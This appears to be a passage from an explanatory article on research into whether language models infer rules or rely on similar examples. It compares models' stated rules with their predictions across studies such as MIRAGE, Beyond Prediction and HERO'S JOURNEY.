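Practice did teach a larger model to produce the correct form. Yang and colleagues replaced 3% of the training text for SmolLM2-1.7B with synthetic documents that defined endings, asked about them and gave the answers. The model's P(copy) started at 0.82 and fell almost to zero within 50 million tokens. After a billion tokens, it wrote the correct form on 99.4% of prompts, compared with 1.3% for the same model trained on ordinary text. Real passages that defined a term and used it later had no such effect, so the model had to practise answering questions with definitions, not just read them.

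It is not surprising that the synthetic documents helped, since they had the same format as the test. A second version, tested on the 360-million-parameter model, is more informative because its documents required only combinations already shown with another invented word. With these documents, the model wrote the missing form on 65% and 77% of test prompts in two runs, compared with 71% and 84% with documents that required missing combinations. So the model could learn to build new combinations without practising them directly.

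Adding this skill to five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters did not reliably improve their results on other tests of combining known parts. For exercises in a different format, a language model rewrote real documents to include definitions of labels, terms or rules, followed by a question about them. Training on these exercises raised SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy at classifying questions with made-up labels by 17.6 percentage points, but made no difference to its performance on the wug task.

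An earlier experiment found a similar effect of practice. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, also showed models three combinations of two features and asked about the fourth. With stars and circles as labels, their design looks like this:

| First feature | Second feature | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | X | star |
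| A | W | star |
| B | W | circle |
| B | X | ? |

The simplest rule uses only the first feature and gives "circle". But BX shares one feature with AX and one with BW, so a model that compares it with the examples should choose "star" and "circle" about equally often. Small transformers trained on artificial data chose the two labels about equally often when the examples were in the prompt, but they followed the rule when researchers trained them on sequences that required it.

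Chan and colleagues also gave a 70-billion-parameter language model a version of the test with colours, shapes and nonsense labels. It followed the rule to some extent, while a 1-billion-parameter model relied almost entirely on similarity. They compared the results with a control in which colour and shape predicted the label equally well, because the large model tended to group things by colour anyway.

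### Right predictions from wrong rules

A wug prompt includes the definitions, but when a model has to infer a rule from examples alone, it can answer a new case correctly without having found the rule. *MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with rules for changing lists of numbers. One rule turns [A, B, C] into [B+C, B+C, C], so [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7]. The models received five examples of a rule, then had to state the rule in one task and apply it to a new list in another.

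On lists of three numbers, GPT-4o stated the right rule 41% of the time but gave the right new list 68% of the time. For Claude 3.5 the figures were 44% and 79%. The gap also appeared in nearly all the other tests, which used longer lists, strings of letters, computer code and everyday situations.

Li and colleagues tested whether a list is just easier to guess than a rule by giving the models three examples and altering one so that it broke the rule. GPT-4o's score for stating rules fell from 50% to 13%, and its score for new lists fell from 66% to 15%. If it had been guessing the lists, changing an example should have affected its score much less.

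The models did better when the examples resembled the new list. With five examples of five-number lists, GPT-4o was right 66% of the time on average. This rose to 84% when every number in the examples was within 1 of the corresponding number in the new list, and fell to 49% when every number was further away. A model that had found the rule should not need similar examples. But the model was not just copying the answer from the most similar example, since that answer can be close and still wrong. Under the rule above, [3, 3, 7] becomes [10, 10, 7], which is close to the right answer for [3, 4, 7] but not the same. The model has to adjust the example's answer, perhaps with a partial rule that works well for similar lists.

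Five examples may also fit more than one rule, so a model could state a reasonable rule and still be marked wrong. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, dealt with this problem by using many more examples and checking that only one rule fitted them. Each item had seven or eight features, each of them low, medium or high, and a label of HELP or HURT. They created 48 rules of three types:

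- **AND:** every condition must hold. For example, an item helps if features 1, 2 and 4 are each low or medium.
- **OR:** at least one condition must hold.
- **m-of-K:** at least a certain number of the conditions must hold, such as two out of three.

The prompts contained 100 or 200 demonstrations, split evenly between the two labels. Liu and colleagues checked every possible rule and confirmed that only one fit all the demonstrations in 47 of the 48 cases with 100 demonstrations, and in all 48 cases with 200. Far fewer demonstrations were usually enough to identify the rule. When the models had to state a rule, the prompt also specified which of the three types it was.

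The table shows how often each model correctly predicted a new item's label, followed by how often the rule it stated gave the right label for the same items. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | AND | OR | m-of-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83% / 63% | 80% / 50% | 73% / 53% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 73% / 56% | 74% / 51% | 71% / 51% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72% / 58% | 77% / 50% | 67% / 51% |
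| Mistral-Small-24B | 77% / 52% | 69% / 51% | 68% / 51% |

Most of the stated rules were little better than guessing. The models never listed exactly the right features, and on average they included 6.6 to 7.5 of the seven or eight available. Liu and colleagues also counted a stated rule as correct if it gave the same labels as the true rule, even if it listed an unnecessary feature. By this measure, Qwen2.5-72B found 6% of the AND rules and no rules of any other type. The other three models found no rules.

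### How much of the rule do the predictions require?

A model can reach the accuracy in the table with only part of a rule. Take an AND rule with three relevant features, each of which may be low or medium. Suppose that a model has found only one of these features and answers HELP whenever that feature has an allowed level. It will be right about every HELP item. It will also be right about 9 out of 19 HURT items, because those are the ones in which this feature has the wrong level. As half the test items have each label, its accuracy is:

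```
using one relevant feature:   (1 + 9/19) / 2  ≈ 74%
using two relevant features:  (1 + 15/19) / 2 ≈ 89%
```

The four models scored 72% to 83% on AND rules, which is possible without knowing the whole rule. They could equally have compared each new item with similar demonstrations. Either way, their predictions contained useful information that their stated rules left out. On one set of items, Qwen2.5-72B correctly predicted 84 labels that its stated rule got wrong, while the reverse happened 18 times.

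When Liu and colleagues gave models a hint listing the relevant features and their allowed levels, most models stated the correct rule nearly every time. For AND and OR rules, the hint contained the whole rule, so the models only had to repeat it. The researchers then added one wrong level for each feature to the hint. Mistral's success rate fell from 100% to 16% on OR rules and from 100% to 3% on m-of-K rules. The demonstrations in the same prompt were enough to expose the error, so Mistral seems to have relied on the hint without properly checking it against them.

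Asking the models to reason in writing before stating a rule did not reliably help, and neither did asking them to criticise and revise their answers. But all four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and none was a dedicated reasoning model.

In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in some newer models, including Gemini-3.1-Flash. Their test is a text adventure in which the player must work out from past adventures which weapon defeats a guardian, or which steps to take and in what order. Models that stated the rules better also tended to complete the tasks more efficiently, with a correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.85 for the seven people who took part. Some models did fairly well even though they could state hardly any of the rules, and they did better than people who had also failed to find the rules.

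Copying can explain some of that success. In one task, the guardian's class determined whether its role affected the size or the colour of the weapon. Zheng and colleagues varied how many past adventures two of the models could read. The models' success rose and fell with the chance of picking the right weapon at random from those in the adventures, rather than continuing to improve as the adventures revealed more of the rule.

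### Could a model know a rule that it cannot state?

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) point out in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* that people can learn rules they cannot put into words. A model that fails to state a rule may therefore still have learned it.

Their own results give this reply some support. GPT-4 learned the meaning of an invented adjective such as "wudsy", which might mean "blue or small", from objects labelled true or false. On rules that combined features using words like "and", "or" and "not", it labelled 98.7% of the later objects correctly, slightly better than people did. Loo and colleagues then repeated the test but made GPT-4 state its rule before labelling each new set of objects. At the end, its stated rule was equivalent to the true one in only 44.1% of cases.

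In this second test, GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated rule for 96.3% of objects. But GPT-4 wrote the rule first, so it may have been following what it had just written rather than describing the rule it really used. Its accuracy also fell to 93.4%, most likely because GPT-4 had been using something better than the rules it could write down when it didn't have to state one. Each list of objects was run only once, so part of the drop could be chance.

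The reply is weaker for Liu and colleagues' results, because the predictions themselves were often wrong. Llama-3.1-70B labelled every new item correctly when it was given an AND rule in plain English, but only 73% of them when it had to rely on the demonstrations. If it had worked out the full rule in a form it could use, it should have done much better, whether or not it could describe the rule. So the models probably had worked out only part of the rule, or relied on similar examples.

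Training can improve both abilities, but it can also separate them. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model than most of those in the main test, on 3,000 m-of-K rules:

| Training | Stated the right rule | Predicted the right label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 64% |
| Stating rules only | 96% | 50% |
| Stating rules and predicting labels | 97% | 98% |

After practising only how to state rules, the model found nearly all of them, but its labels were no better than guesses. A model that states a rule correctly may therefore not use it. The training may also have disrupted the model's ability to answer in the required form, since it never practised writing HELP or HURT. When it practised both stating rules and labelling, it did well at both, and it did about equally well on AND and OR rules, which it had not seen in training.

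These results show that even a 7-billion-parameter model can learn to extract a complete rule from the demonstrations. The untrained model might already have had the rule and only needed to learn how to express it, but its 64% accuracy makes that unlikely.

Testing the model's behaviour could work better than asking it to describe the rule. An experimenter could change one relevant feature of a HELP item from the demonstrations so that the rule now gives HURT. The new item would still closely resemble the original, so a model that relied on similarity would tend to answer HELP. Changing each relevant feature in turn could show which parts of the rule the model uses, even if it cannot state any of them.
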